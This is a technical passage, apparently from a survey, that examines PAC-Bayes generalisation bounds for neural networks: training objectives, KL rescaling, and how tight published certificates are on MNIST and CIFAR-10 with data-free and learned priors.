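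The substitute loss further distorts the trade-off between training loss and KL divergence. In the run behind the second column, the training error was 20.7 percent, about 3.6 times the rescaled cross-entropy of 5.8 percent. One more unit of KL divergence raised the certificate on the error rate as much as 1.34 more training errors, which at that ratio correspond to about 0.38 units of cross-entropy. In the quadratic objective, one unit of KL divergence would count as much as 1.40 units of cross-entropy, almost four times as many.

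To correct for this, García-Pérez and colleagues estimate the error rate as a multiple of the cross-entropy, since the two rose almost in proportion during training. They take the multiple from running averages, apply it to the loss gradient, and evaluate the exchange rate at the error rate instead of the cross-entropy. This lowered the certificates on the error rate for all three objectives they tested but raised those on the cross-entropy.

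### Differentiating the inverted bound

Training can also use kl inversion directly, even though it has no closed form. The bound B satisfies kl(p̂||B) = K. If p̂ and K change slightly, B must change so that the equation still holds, and differentiating both sides gives

∇B = ξ · [ ( log((1 − p̂)/(1 − B)) − log(p̂/B) )·∇p̂ + ∇K ]

ξ = B(1 − B)/(B − p̂)

One finds B by bisection and inserts it into the formula. This is implicit differentiation, and it adds almost no computation to a step. Both coefficients must be positive, because the bound increases with the loss and the divergence. The signs are worth checking in code, since the appendix of García-Pérez and colleagues has the wrong sign on the K term, and *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) has the wrong sign on the p̂ term.

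García-Pérez and colleagues present the method as a generalisation of one that Germain and colleagues used for linear classifiers in 2009. They suggest that later work had overlooked it, but Reeb and colleagues published both derivatives in 2018 and used them to train Gaussian processes, a type of probabilistic regression model. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) also uses them, and Clerico and colleagues trained neural networks with them.

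The quadratic objective has an advantage when the bound is very loose. As B approaches 1, ξ approaches zero and training almost stops. At a loss of 0.2 and K = 5, ξ is about 0.001, while the derivative of the quadratic formula with respect to K is about 2. The quadratic formula keeps increasing past 1, so it still provides a gradient when its value is vacuous. Foong and colleagues note that Dziugaite and Roy used Pinsker's inequality in training to get around the vanishing gradient.

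### Rescaling the KL term

Before this analysis, researchers often reduced the weight of the KL term by trial and error. Blundell and colleagues trained networks in 2015 on the objective p̂ₓ + η·KL(Q||Q0)/n, where η is a positive number. Their Bayesian derivation gives η = 1, but they treated η as a setting to tune. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues interpret tuning η as a search over regions of different sizes around the prior, because a smaller η lets the posterior move further from the prior.

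They also tried multiplying the KL term in the quadratic objective by a small factor η, because the term tended to dominate training and hold the posterior near the prior. They give η as 0.0001 in the text and 0.001 in the caption of the results. Training and test errors fell, but the divergence rose so much that the certificates got worse, because such a small η gives the KL term less weight than minimising the certificate requires. For the objective of Blundell and colleagues, the η that gave the lowest certificate was always 0.1, the largest value tested.

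García-Pérez and colleagues show what η has to correct. Suppose the ideal gradient has coefficients a and b, and the objective in use has coefficients a′ and b′. Multiplying the KL part of the second gradient by

η = (b/a) / (b′/a′)

makes the two point in the same direction. For the quadratic objective at the values in the second column of the table, η would be about 0.62 to match kl inversion on the cross-entropy, and about 0.27 to match it on the error rate. They found that the best η can also exceed 1, and therefore call the method KL modulation instead of KL attenuation. Once they had tuned η, all three objectives reached the same certificate on the error rate.

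The right η changes as p̂ and K change, so a constant η can match the ideal gradient only near one point. García-Pérez and colleagues argue that matching it at a good minimum is enough. The rescaled objective also has zero gradient there, and they assume without proof that the point is still a minimum. Finding η this way takes several training runs, whereas implicit differentiation computes the right value at every step.

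Changing η in training is safe because it affects only the choice of posterior. The certificate must include the full KL divergence because the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality is proved only for that quantity. For example, the earlier lookup table misclassifies about 90 percent of new images, and its full divergence of about 69,000 correctly gives a useless bound of 90 percent. Multiplying the divergence by 0.001 would reduce K to 0.0026 and falsely certify an error rate of at most 0.26 percent.

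## Measured tightness with data-free priors

A data-free prior uses no training examples, so the bound can use all of them. But the KL divergence is large, because the posterior has to move from a random network to one that classifies well. On MNIST, networks trained on the quadratic objective with such priors have certificates three to four times their test error.

### The first non-vacuous values

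In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) tried to explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data. Zhang and colleagues had recently shown that gradient descent can fit even randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. Bounds based on a network's size don't explain this performance on new data, because on MNIST they are vacuous once the first layer has 72 units.

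Dziugaite and Roy hypothesised that gradient descent finds a good solution only if a large region of almost equally good solutions surrounds it. A posterior spread over such a region would have a low training error and a moderate divergence. In 2001, Langford and Caruana had looked for such regions in networks with two hidden units by testing how much noise each weight could tolerate. This method does not work in a large network, where changing a single weight often has no noticeable effect. Dziugaite and Roy instead started from an ordinarily trained network and adjusted all the posterior's means and spreads together by gradient descent on the square-root bound.

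Their prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights. They fixed an infinite list of possible variances in advance and chose one after training. They gave the j-th variance a share of the failure probability proportional to 1/j², so by the union bound, choosing it adds log(π²j²/6) to the numerator of the complexity term. This is 9.7 for the hundredth variance.

Dziugaite and Roy computed bounds on the error rate of networks trained to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. Across several architectures, their bounds were between 16 and 22 percent, while bounds from held-out data were around 3 percent. They acknowledged that their bounds were loose, but knew of no earlier non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples.

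### Ten-class MNIST

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the task with all ten digits and all 60,000 training images. They tried several settings for each objective and kept the run with the lowest certificate on the error rate. The table gives their results for the randomised classifier with Gaussian priors. The last objective listed for each network is the one from Blundell and colleagues, with the KL term multiplied by 0.1.

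| Network | Training objective | KL divergence / n | Training error | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Quadratic | 0.138 | 0.095 | 0.316 | 0.092 |
| Fully connected | λ | 0.186 | 0.074 | 0.328 | 0.073 |
| Fully connected | Square-root | 0.081 | 0.153 | 0.330 | 0.141 |
| Fully connected | Blundell | 0.686 | 0.024 | 0.552 | 0.029 |
| Convolutional | Quadratic | 0.104 | 0.054 | 0.217 | 0.051 |
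| Convolutional | λ | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.220 | 0.040 |
| Convolutional | Square-root | 0.062 | 0.093 | 0.228 | 0.087 |
| Convolutional | Blundell | 0.395 | 0.012 | 0.365 | 0.015 |

The quadratic objective gave the lowest certificate for both networks, but its certificates are far above the test error. For the fully connected network, the certificate is 31.6 percent and the test error is 9.2 percent. A bound computed from the 10,000 held-out test images would be about 9.8 percent at 97.5 percent confidence.

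Training error is close to test error in every row, so these networks hardly overfit. Almost all of the gap between the certificate and test error comes from the divergence term.

The choice among the quadratic, λ and square-root objectives affected the certificate much less than the test error. For the fully connected network, the three certificates were within 1.5 percentage points of each other, while test error ranged from 7.3 to 14.1 percent. The square-root objective gives the KL term the most weight when the loss is low, so it kept the posterior closest to the prior. The resulting classifier had the highest test error, but the smaller KL divergence offset most of that increase in the certificate.

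The λ-bound equals the quadratic bound at the best λ, so the two objectives have the same minimum. They led to different posteriors because training did not reach that minimum. One likely reason for the difference is that λ started at 1, where K and the loss have equal weight. The quadratic objective gives K much more weight early in training, when the loss is high and the divergence is small, which keeps the posterior closer to the prior.

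All these classifiers are also less accurate than the same architectures trained without a bound, which had test errors of 1.5 percent (fully connected) and 0.9 percent (convolutional). For the convolutional network with the quadratic objective, shrinking the KL term during training lowered test error from 5.1 to 3.1 percent but raised the certificate from 21.7 to 28.2 percent. Replacing the Gaussian distributions with Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, did not help in this case, giving a certificate of 24.3 percent and a test error of 6.8 percent.

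### What the quadratic formula gives for these networks

The certificates above come from kl inversion, but we can find the value of the quadratic formula from the reported training errors and divergences. For the fully connected network trained on the quadratic objective, the logarithmic term adds only 0.0002 to the divergence of 0.1383 per example, so K is 0.1385 and

L(Q) ≤ 0.0951 + 0.1385 + √(2 × 0.0951 × 0.1385 + 0.1385²) = 0.447

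The next table compares this with the other closed forms, for both networks trained on the quadratic objective.

| Bound | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.447 | 0.306 |
| Tighter refined Pinsker | 0.419 | 0.294 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.396 | 0.263 |
| Square-root | 0.358 | 0.282 |
| Kl inversion (published certificate) | 0.316 | 0.217 |

The quadratic bound is the loosest of the five for both networks, looser even than the square-root bound it was meant to improve on. It is smaller than the square-root bound only when its value is below 1/4. With a training error of 9.5 percent, this requires K to be below 0.048, and here K is almost three times that. The square-root bound is also smaller for the other six networks in the first table.

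The quadratic bound exceeds the fully connected network's test error by 35 percentage points. Kl inversion reduces this gap by 13 points, and the other 22 remain because the posterior's divergence from the prior is large.

### Why the divergence is so large

The fully connected network has a divergence of about 8,300, or about 0.01 for each of its 836,000 weights. If each weight kept its prior standard deviation, that divergence would allow its mean to move by 0.14 prior standard deviations. The divergence grows with the square of the distance, so moving twice as far would quadruple it.

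With a wider prior, moving the weights the same distance adds less to the divergence, but the weights are noisier. The posterior can reduce the noise by narrowing, which also adds to the divergence. Halving the standard deviation of a single weight adds 0.32. Halving all of them would add 266,000 in this network, and the certificate would then be at least 98 percent even with no training errors. Training therefore has to be selective about which weights' distributions it narrows. In a convolutional network where every weight started with a standard deviation of 0.05, training mainly narrowed those in the input and output layers.

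Part of the divergence is unrelated to the classifier's predictions. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) start from a symmetry of networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's predictions unchanged but changes the divergence. Suppose a unit has one incoming weight with mean 4 and one outgoing weight with mean 1, and the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The means contribute (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5 to the divergence. Halving the incoming mean and doubling the outgoing one makes both 2, which reduces this contribution to 4.

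The theorem allows any posterior, so one can rescale it after training without correcting the bound. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that, for a Gaussian prior centred on zero, there is a single best rescaling, and that adjusting one unit at a time converges to it. They tested the method on fully connected MNIST networks with up to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million. It typically cut the divergence to about a quarter and the bound to about half, and made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous.

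### The 2019 figures

Rivasplata and colleagues report much better results in the preprint that introduced the quadratic bound. They give a risk bound of 2.3 percent and a test error of 1.4 percent on MNIST, and state that their priors were data-free. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, who include Rivasplata and Szepesvári from the preprint, later obtained a bound of 31.6 percent and a test error of 9.2 percent with a data-free prior and a similar network.

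The later paper does not explain the change. It repeats the preprint's comparison with earlier work by Dziugaite and Roy, but uses results with learned priors in place of the data-free ones.

Rivasplata and colleagues do not name the loss that the 2.3 percent refers to. It is probably the clipped cross-entropy, since they describe the same plot as the risk upper bound in the text and as the training objective in the caption, and they describe no separate calculation for the error rate. If it is, the bound and the test error measure different losses, and comparing them is not much use for judging tightness.

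However, the choice of loss cannot explain the whole difference. The quadratic formula is at least 2K for any loss, so a value of 0.023 requires K to be at most 0.0115, a twelfth of the later figure. If the bound did apply to the error rate, and training error was also about 1.4 percent, even kl inversion would require K to be at most 0.0021.

The 2019 network also had three hidden layers instead of two and trained for a million steps instead of 24,000. The divergence rose quickly at first and then fell, so longer training may have reduced it. But in the later MNIST experiments with data-free priors, posteriors closer to the prior generally made more errors, whereas the 2019 network would have had both a much smaller divergence and a much lower test error.

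Another entry in the preprint suggests that its bounds leave something out. For Mushroom, a dataset of 8,124 examples, Rivasplata and colleagues list a bound of 0.0 in a table that gives other values to three decimals. Even with no training errors, no divergence and δ = 1, the quadratic formula would give 2 log(2√8,124)/8,124 = 0.0013 and kl inversion would give 0.0006, both of which round to 0.001. A penalty that was too small in both training and evaluation would fit all of these figures, but the two papers do not contain enough detail to test this. The 2.3 percent is therefore not reliable evidence of how tight the quadratic bound is.

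### Other training objectives

García-Pérez and colleagues compared the quadratic objective with the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound and with direct training on kl inversion, using fully connected networks on MNIST with data-free priors. The table lists the certificates on the error rate in three versions of the experiment.

| Version | Quadratic | Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | Kl inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
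| Trained on the cross-entropy | 0.425 | 0.335 | 0.356 |
| Gradient corrected for the error rate | 0.345 | 0.329 | 0.325 |
| KL term rescaled by a tuned factor | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.315 |

In the first version, test errors were 29.2, 16.3 and 19.7 percent respectively. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reached a certificate of 0.316 with the quadratic objective on a similar network. This equals the best certificate in the new experiments, where the quadratic objective appears far worse than its rivals.

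The reported losses and divergences give a quadratic objective of 0.196 for the network of García-Pérez and colleagues and 0.330 for that of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. Both networks were trained on this objective, and the first does much better on it, but unexpectedly its certificate on the error rate is 11 points worse. A network that stayed at the prior and gave every digit equal probability would have an objective of 0.208.

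The objective can be low even when the network has learned very little, because the rescaled cross-entropy is small even for a network that guesses. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues selected runs by their certificate on the error rate, which favours posteriors that have moved further from the prior, and this probably explains their better result. Correcting the gradient and rescaling the KL term also favour such posteriors. For the quadratic objective, the divergence per example rose from 0.033 in the first version to 0.107 in the third.

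### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is much harder than MNIST but also has ten classes, so guessing gives an error rate of 0.9. García-Pérez and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on it with data-free priors and the corrected gradient. For a network with 315,722 weights, the certificates were 0.823 with the quadratic objective, 0.773 with refined Tolstikhin–Seldin and 0.758 with kl inversion.

No test errors are reported, so the tightness of these certificates is unknown. The training errors were 76, 64 and 58 percent, which means much of each certificate reflects a poor classifier rather than a loose bound. A network with 9,946 weights did slightly better, with a certificate of 0.738 for kl inversion. With a five-layer network of 12,266 weights, only kl inversion gave a certificate below 0.9. In larger networks the divergence went to zero, so the posterior stayed at the prior and the bounds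 were vacuous.

García-Pérez and colleagues describe these as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10. As worded, the claim is wrong, because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already published such bounds with learned priors. García-Pérez and colleagues set learned priors aside, arguing that using them on a task this hard amounts to splitting the data into training and test sets.

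The claim is also false when restricted to data-free priors. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues published non-vacuous CIFAR-10 bounds for compressed networks, using a prior that favours networks with short descriptions and needs no training data. Zhou and colleagues applied a similar approach to pruned networks in 2019. The claim may still hold for uncompressed networks trained directly on a PAC-Bayes bound, although Rivasplata and colleagues mentioned unpublished CIFAR-10 certificates of about three times the test error.

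### A prior over data distributions

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) reports much lower MNIST certificates, but they are not valid because the proof has a gap. For a convolutional network with 4.2 million weights, the certificate is 8.8 percent and the test error is 0.8 percent. Two smaller convolutional networks have certificates of about 9.4 percent and test errors of 1.0 percent.

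The method puts the prior on data distributions instead of weights. It uses a Dirichlet process, which generates random probability distributions. Training a network on a data distribution drawn from this process gives random weights, whose distribution is the prior Q0. Updating the process with the 60,000 training images and repeating the procedure gives the posterior Q.

Processing two random quantities in the same way cannot increase the KL divergence between their distributions. Vashishtha correctly argues that the divergence between the two weight distributions is therefore at most the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes. To compute the latter, he divides the space of images into 256 cells and compares only the probabilities the two processes give to each cell. This reduction is also a form of processing, so the result is a lower limit on the divergence between the processes.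 The bound needs an upper limit on the divergence between the weight distributions, which the cell calculation does not provide.

The full divergence between the processes is infinite because the updated process gives positive probability to each exact training image, while the original process, which starts from a uniform distribution, almost surely gives them none.

The theorem allows any division into cells, including a single cell that contains everything, and this case shows that it cannot be right. The computed divergence is then zero, and with n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05 the penalty is 0.9 percentage points for every network. The theorem would certify an error rate of at most 0.9 percent for a network that had memorised 60,000 randomly labelled digits, although its true error rate would be 90 percent. With the 256 cells used in the experiments, the penalty is 8.7 points for all six networks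 tested, and the memorising network would be certified at 8.7 percent.

It is also unclear whether the prior is independent of the sample. Vashishtha fixes the parameters of the process in advance, but requires only that the cells be independent of the labels. The PAC-Bayes theorem requires independence from the images as well, and he does not say how he chose the cells for MNIST.

Vashishtha contrasts his certificates with conventional bounds of 148 to 947 percent for networks with more than 100,000 weights. Those bounds use a standard Gaussian prior centred on zero and a posterior that was not trained to lower the bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained their valid certificate of 31.6 percent for a network with 836,000 weights, using a prior centred on the initial weights and a trained posterior.

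## Measured tightness with priors learned from part of the data

When the prior is learned from part of the data, the certificates are 1.2 to 1.5 times the test error, compared with three to four times when it is not. The posterior starts from a network that already classifies well, so it has to move much less. Critics object that such a certificate is little more than a held-out test of the prior.

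### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues centred the prior on a network trained in the ordinary way on 50 percent of the training images for MNIST and 50 or 70 percent for CIFAR-10. This network overfitted easily, so they trained it with dropout, which switches off random units at each step. They then trained the posterior on all the images. The table gives their results for the quadratic objective, with test errors for the randomised classifier. The last column gives the certificate after training on the square-root objective instead.

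| Network | Data for prior | KL divergence / n | Certificate | Test error | Test error of prior mean | Certificate, square-root objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 0.0010 | 0.0279 | 0.0202 | 0.0202 | 0.0284 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 0.0001 | 0.0155 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0166 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | 0.0089 | 0.3034 | 0.2452 | 0.2518 | 0.2901 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 70% | 0.0026 | 0.2502 | 0.2137 | 0.2169 | 0.2377 |
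| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | 50% | 0.0042 | 0.2256 | 0.1809 | 0.1914 | 0.2127 |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | 70% | 0.0015 | 0.1832 | 0.1568 | 0.1587 | 0.1758 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 0.0053 | 0.2174 | 0.1668 | 0.1688 | 0.1954 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 0.0028 | 0.1806 | 0.1463 | 0.1490 | 0.1667 |

For the fully connected MNIST network, learning the prior lowered the certificate from 31.6 to 2.8 percent and the test error from 9.2 to 2.0 percent. The divergence per example fell by a factor of more than 100.

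The quadratic formula is also tight when the divergences are this small. The next table compares three formulas, using the value of K that each published certificate implies.

| Network | Square-root | Quadratic | Kl inversion (published certificate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.044 | 0.0285 | 0.0279 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.0244 | 0.0156 | 0.0155 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.181 |

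With a prior learned from part of the data, the quadratic bound for the convolutional MNIST network is within 0.0001 of the kl-inverted value, whereas it was 0.09 above that value with a data-free prior.

### Where the square-root objective did better

On CIFAR-10, the square-root objective gave a lower certificate than the quadratic objective in all six settings, although its test error was 0.1 to 0.9 points higher. It also gave a lower certificate on MNIST when Laplace distributions replaced the Gaussians (0.0155 against 0.0167).

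The figures do not fit Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' explanation of the CIFAR-10 result, which is that Pinsker's inequality is tighter than its refined version above one quarter. The quadratic and square-root objectives were both applied to the rescaled cross-entropy, which was below 0.1 in all these runs, and the certificates all came from kl inversion. For the 15-layer network with 70 percent of the data in the prior, the quadratic objective is 0.077 for the posterior trained on it and 0.071 for the posterior trained on the square-root objective. Training on the quadratic objective therefore minimised it less well than training on the square-root objective did.

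With learned priors, as with data-free ones, the square-root objective kept the posterior closer to the prior. The posterior trained on the quadratic objective had a training error 0.35 points lower, but its divergence from the prior was about nine times as large. The extra divergence raised its certificate by more than the lower error reduced it, so the certificate was 1.4 points higher.

### The sample size behind the certificates

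The published certificates may be too low, because they appear to use the wrong sample size. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues write that they evaluate the bound only on examples not used to learn the prior, so that the prior is independent of them. For MNIST, n should therefore be 30,000, and the logarithmic term alone contributes 0.00032 to K.

The convolutional network has a reported training error of 0.0127 and a certificate of 0.0155. These figures imply K = kl(0.0127||0.0155) = 0.00027, or at most 0.00029 after allowing for rounding. With n = 30,000, the logarithmic term alone is larger than this, so the certificate would be impossible even if the divergence were zero. With n = 60,000, the logarithmic term is 0.00016, and adding the reported divergence of 0.0001 gives 0.00026, which is close to the implied K.

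The CIFAR-10 figures show the same pattern. For the 15-layer network trained with the square-root objective and a prior learned from 70 percent of the data, the certificate implies K = 0.00052. The logarithmic term is 0.00061 when computed for the 15,000 images not used to learn the prior, but 0.00020 for all 50,000.

If the calculation used the full training set, the reported divergences per example were also divided by too large a number. The table corrects both and leaves the training errors unchanged.

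| Network and objective | Published certificate | With n = examples kept out of the prior | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, quadratic | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| MNIST, convolutional, quadratic | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70%, quadratic | 0.181 | 0.206 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70%, square-root | 0.167 | 0.176 | 0.148 |

This is an inference from rounded figures, and the tables cannot show where the discrepancy arose. The training errors might be averages over all the images, including those used to fit the prior, which would be a second departure from the theorem. Even with the corrected sample size, the certificates are still far closer to the test error than those obtained with data-free priors.

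### How close this is to a held-out test

García-Pérez and colleagues object that using a learned prior amounts to splitting the data into training and test sets. They base this objection on the CIFAR-10 results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, which they read as showing negligible divergence and no gain in performance. John Shawe-Taylor is an author of both papers.

The convolutional MNIST network is the clearest example. The divergence between its posterior and prior is only 0.0001 per example, so the two are almost identical. The network at the centre of the prior misclassifies 1.04 percent of test images, the same as the randomised classifier after posterior training. The prior was fitted to half the data, and the other half was used mainly to measure its error.

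Moving the posterior further from the prior did not help much either. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues scaled down the KL term in the training objective, the test error of this network fell from 1.04 to 1.01 percent, while the certificate almost doubled, from 1.55 to 2.96 percent.

A held-out test bound on the prior mean is lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate. The prior mean made 104 errors on the 10,000 test images. At δ = 0.025, the Chernoff bound on its true error rate is 0.0134, and the exact binomial bound is about 0.0126. The comparison favours the test bound in one respect, because the test bound uses 10,000 extra labelled images that the certificate does not need.

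However, the 30,000 training images kept out of the prior could have served as a test set, so the extra labels are not essential. If the prior mean also misclassified 1.04 percent of those images, the Chernoff bound would be 0.0121 and would apply to a single fixed network.

The certificate is higher than this test bound for two main reasons. Averaging over sampled weights adds an allowance of about 0.0009, which is unnecessary for a fixed network. The PAC-Bayes-kl inequality also includes the log(2√n) term, which is 5.8 at n = 30,000, while log(1/δ) is only 3.7. The certificate is looser because it allows any choice of posterior, although training made almost no use of that freedom.

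### What the posterior adds

One defence of learned priors is that every example contributes to learning, and the certificate still applies to a posterior that has improved on the prior.

On CIFAR-10, the randomised classifier trained with the quadratic objective had a lower test error than the prior mean in all six settings, by between 0.2 and about 1 percentage point. The λ objective let the posterior move further from the prior and reduced the error by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The claim by García-Pérez and colleagues that performance did not improve is therefore too strong. But the smallest gains could be due to chance, since an error rate of 15 percent measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.36 points.

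These gains came with much looser guarantees. The largest gain was for the nine-layer network with half the data used to learn the prior. The λ objective lowered test error from 25.2 to 23.1 percent, but the certificate was 37.3 percent. A Chernoff bound on the prior mean, computed from the other 25,000 images, would be about 25.9 percent if the prior mean's error on those images matched its test error. For the 15-layer network with 70 percent of the data used to learn the prior, the quadratic objective lowered test error by 0.3 points and gave a certificate of 18.1 percent, compared with about 15.7 percent for the Chernoff bound.

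Training with the quadratic objective used all the data, but it also did not produce a better classifier than ordinary training. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the same architectures without a bound, setting aside 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation. The 15-layer network trained this way had a test error of 14.1 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for the randomised classifier from the quadratic objective.

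Training the posterior matters more when the prior is poor. In another MNIST experiment, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the prior for only one or two passes through the data, and posterior training then improved the classifier considerably. Posterior training also resisted overfitting, as 1,000 passes did not noticeably worsen the test error or the certificate.

Part of the improvement from posterior training can come from reducing noise in the weights instead of finding better weights. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues separated the two effects in their follow-up study of learned priors. On MNIST, posterior training lowered the error of the randomised classifier from 3.1 to 2.7 percent, but the error of the mean-weight network fell only from 2.8 to 2.7 percent.

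### How much data to give the prior

Using a larger share of the data to learn the prior makes the prior better but leaves fewer examples for computing the bound. The follow-up study varied this share on six datasets, using ordinary training for the prior and the quadratic objective for the posterior. The table gives the certificate followed by the test error for four of them. Spambase has 4,601 examples in total, Bioresponse 3,751, Har 10,299 and MNIST 70,000.

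| Share for prior | Spambase | Bioresponse | Har | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.485 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.494 | 0.789 / 0.758 | 0.321 / 0.220 |
| 10% | 0.213 / 0.153 | 0.344 / 0.315 | 0.072 / 0.063 | 0.082 / 0.075 |
| 25% | 0.197 / 0.133 | 0.314 / 0.270 | 0.042 / 0.036 | 0.047 / 0.046 |
| 50% | 0.127 / 0.065 | 0.291 / 0.258 | 0.037 / 0.024 | 0.030 / 0.027 |
| 75% | 0.144 / 0.056 | 0.305 / 0.258 | 0.035 / 0.023 | 0.028 / 0.023 |
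| 90% | 0.182 / 0.062 | 0.345 / 0.255 | 0.037 / 0.018 | 0.026 / 0.022 |

On Har, fitting the prior to only a tenth of the data lowered the certificate from 78.9 to 7.2 percent. The best share of data for the prior depended on the size of the dataset. MNIST had its lowest certificate when 90 percent of the data was used for the prior, because 6,000 examples remained for the bound. On Spambase, this share left fewer than 400 examples, so the logarithmic term alone contributed about 0.02 to K. The Spambase certificate rose from 12.7 to 18.2 percent as the share went from 50 to 90 percent, although test error fell slightly. This suggests that the follow-up study, unlike the earlier one, counted only the remaining examples in n.

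The follow-up study also found that the divergence did not grow with the size of the network. On Spambase, networks with between 1,404 and 1.5 million weights had divergences of 0.0001 to 0.0006 per example and certificates between 12 and 13 percent. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues see this as promising for large networks. But these posteriors barely moved from their priors, so the result is little evidence of how large the divergence would be if a large network learned substantially after the split.

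According to Foong and colleagues, *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a learned prior can give a lower expected bound than the best possible data-free prior, and that some problems have only vacuous bounds without a learned prior.

Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 equally good classifiers, and that the first ten training examples determine which one training selects. If each is equally likely to be selected, the best data-free prior is uniform, and the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9. A prior that depends on those ten examples can put all its weight on the selected classifier, so the divergence is zero and the bound loses only ten examples. With thousands of such choices, the divergence from a data-free prior could make the bound vacuous.

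Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues nevertheless concluded, according to Foong and colleagues, that a test set would have given tighter bounds.

### Certificates for choosing a model

A certificate can also help choose training settings without a separate validation set. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested this in more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST training images and evaluated the results on the full test set. All runs used a convolutional network, a learned prior and the quadratic objective. The runs differed in the spread of the prior, the dropout rate, and the learning rate and momentum for both the prior and the posterior.

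Runs with lower certificates generally had lower test errors. The relationship was clearest between the certificate on the error rate and the test error of the randomised classifier, and weaker for the network with mean weights, which the bound does not cover. The relationship was also closer among the best runs than among the poor ones. The trend was similar in a second experiment, where the training settings were fixed and the depth and width of fully connected networks varied.

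The follow-up study repeated the 600 runs with a similar result. Good priors led to good certificates, but some runs with mediocre priors also gave good certificates. The prior's spread and the use of dropout strongly affected the certificate, whatever the prior's test error.

These experiments show that certificates can be used to rank models, but not that they rank them better than a validation set does. If the KL divergence is close to zero in every run, ranking by certificate is nearly the same as ranking by error on the examples that were not used to learn the prior. The KL term matters when the posterior has fitted those examples closely, because the error on them then underestimates the risk.

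Choosing among priors by their certificates also requires the union-bound correction, which matters more on small samples. If half of the 6,000 images were used to learn the priors and each of 600 runs used a different prior, the correction would add 6.4 to a logarithmic term of 8.4.

### Small samples

PAC-Bayes might have an advantage when data are scarce, because holding out a test set does the most harm then. Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial classification problems with 30 or 60 examples, where each example was a single number with one of two labels. To make each bound as tight as they could, they trained neural networks to act as learning algorithms that take a dataset and produce a classifier. They used 80,000 problems to optimise one algorithm for each PAC-Bayes bound and one for the test bounds, then compared the average bounds on 1,024 new problems at δ = 0.1.

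The share of examples used to learn the prior, or to train the classifier for the test bounds, ranged from 0 to 80 percent. With 40 percent of the examples used for the prior, Catoni's bound and a learned convex function were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test bound. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound was the loosest of the PAC-Bayes bounds. With 18 examples left to compute the bound, its log(2√n) term is 2.1, almost as large as log(1/δ), which is 2.3.

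The binomial test bound, with 40 percent of the examples used for training, was the tightest, which is consistent with the limit that Foong and colleagues proved for PAC-Bayes bounds. The Chernoff bound can be much looser than the binomial bound on small samples. For one error in 18 examples at δ = 0.1, the Chernoff bound is 24 percent and the binomial bound is 20 percent.

The binomial test bound gave the tightest guarantee, but at a 40 percent share, the classifiers trained for the test bounds had roughly twice the true risk of those trained for PAC-Bayes. The test-bound classifiers had learned from only 12 of the 30 examples, while the PAC-Bayes posteriors had used all of them. The binomial bound is therefore the better choice here if the goal is the lowest provable error rate, and PAC-Bayes is better if the goal is mainly a good classifier.

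### Reusing data across stages

With a simple split, whether the prior was fitted to ten examples or 10,000 affects the bound only through n and the posterior's error and divergence. Seldin calls this a leaky pipeline because each update loses information about how much confidence the prior deserves.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, recover some of this information by splitting the risk into two parts. Let Q1 be a distribution learned from the first part of the data, and Q the final posterior. For any γ between 0 and 1,

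L(Q) = [ L(Q) − γL(Q1) ] + γL(Q1)

The bound on L(Q1) can use all n examples, because Q1 is a posterior whose prior does not depend on the data. The bound on the bracketed term uses Q1 as the prior, so it can use only the examples held out when learning Q1.

The split helps because Q and Q1 tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose both misclassify the same 10 percent of inputs and γ is ½. The quantity in the bracket is then ½ on those inputs and 0 on the rest, so it varies half as much as the error, and a suitable bound has a smaller margin. Ordinary kl inversion cannot exploit this smaller variation. The bracket can take four values on a single example, depending on whether each classifier is wrong, so Wu and colleagues break it into three yes-or-no quantities and apply kl inversion to each.

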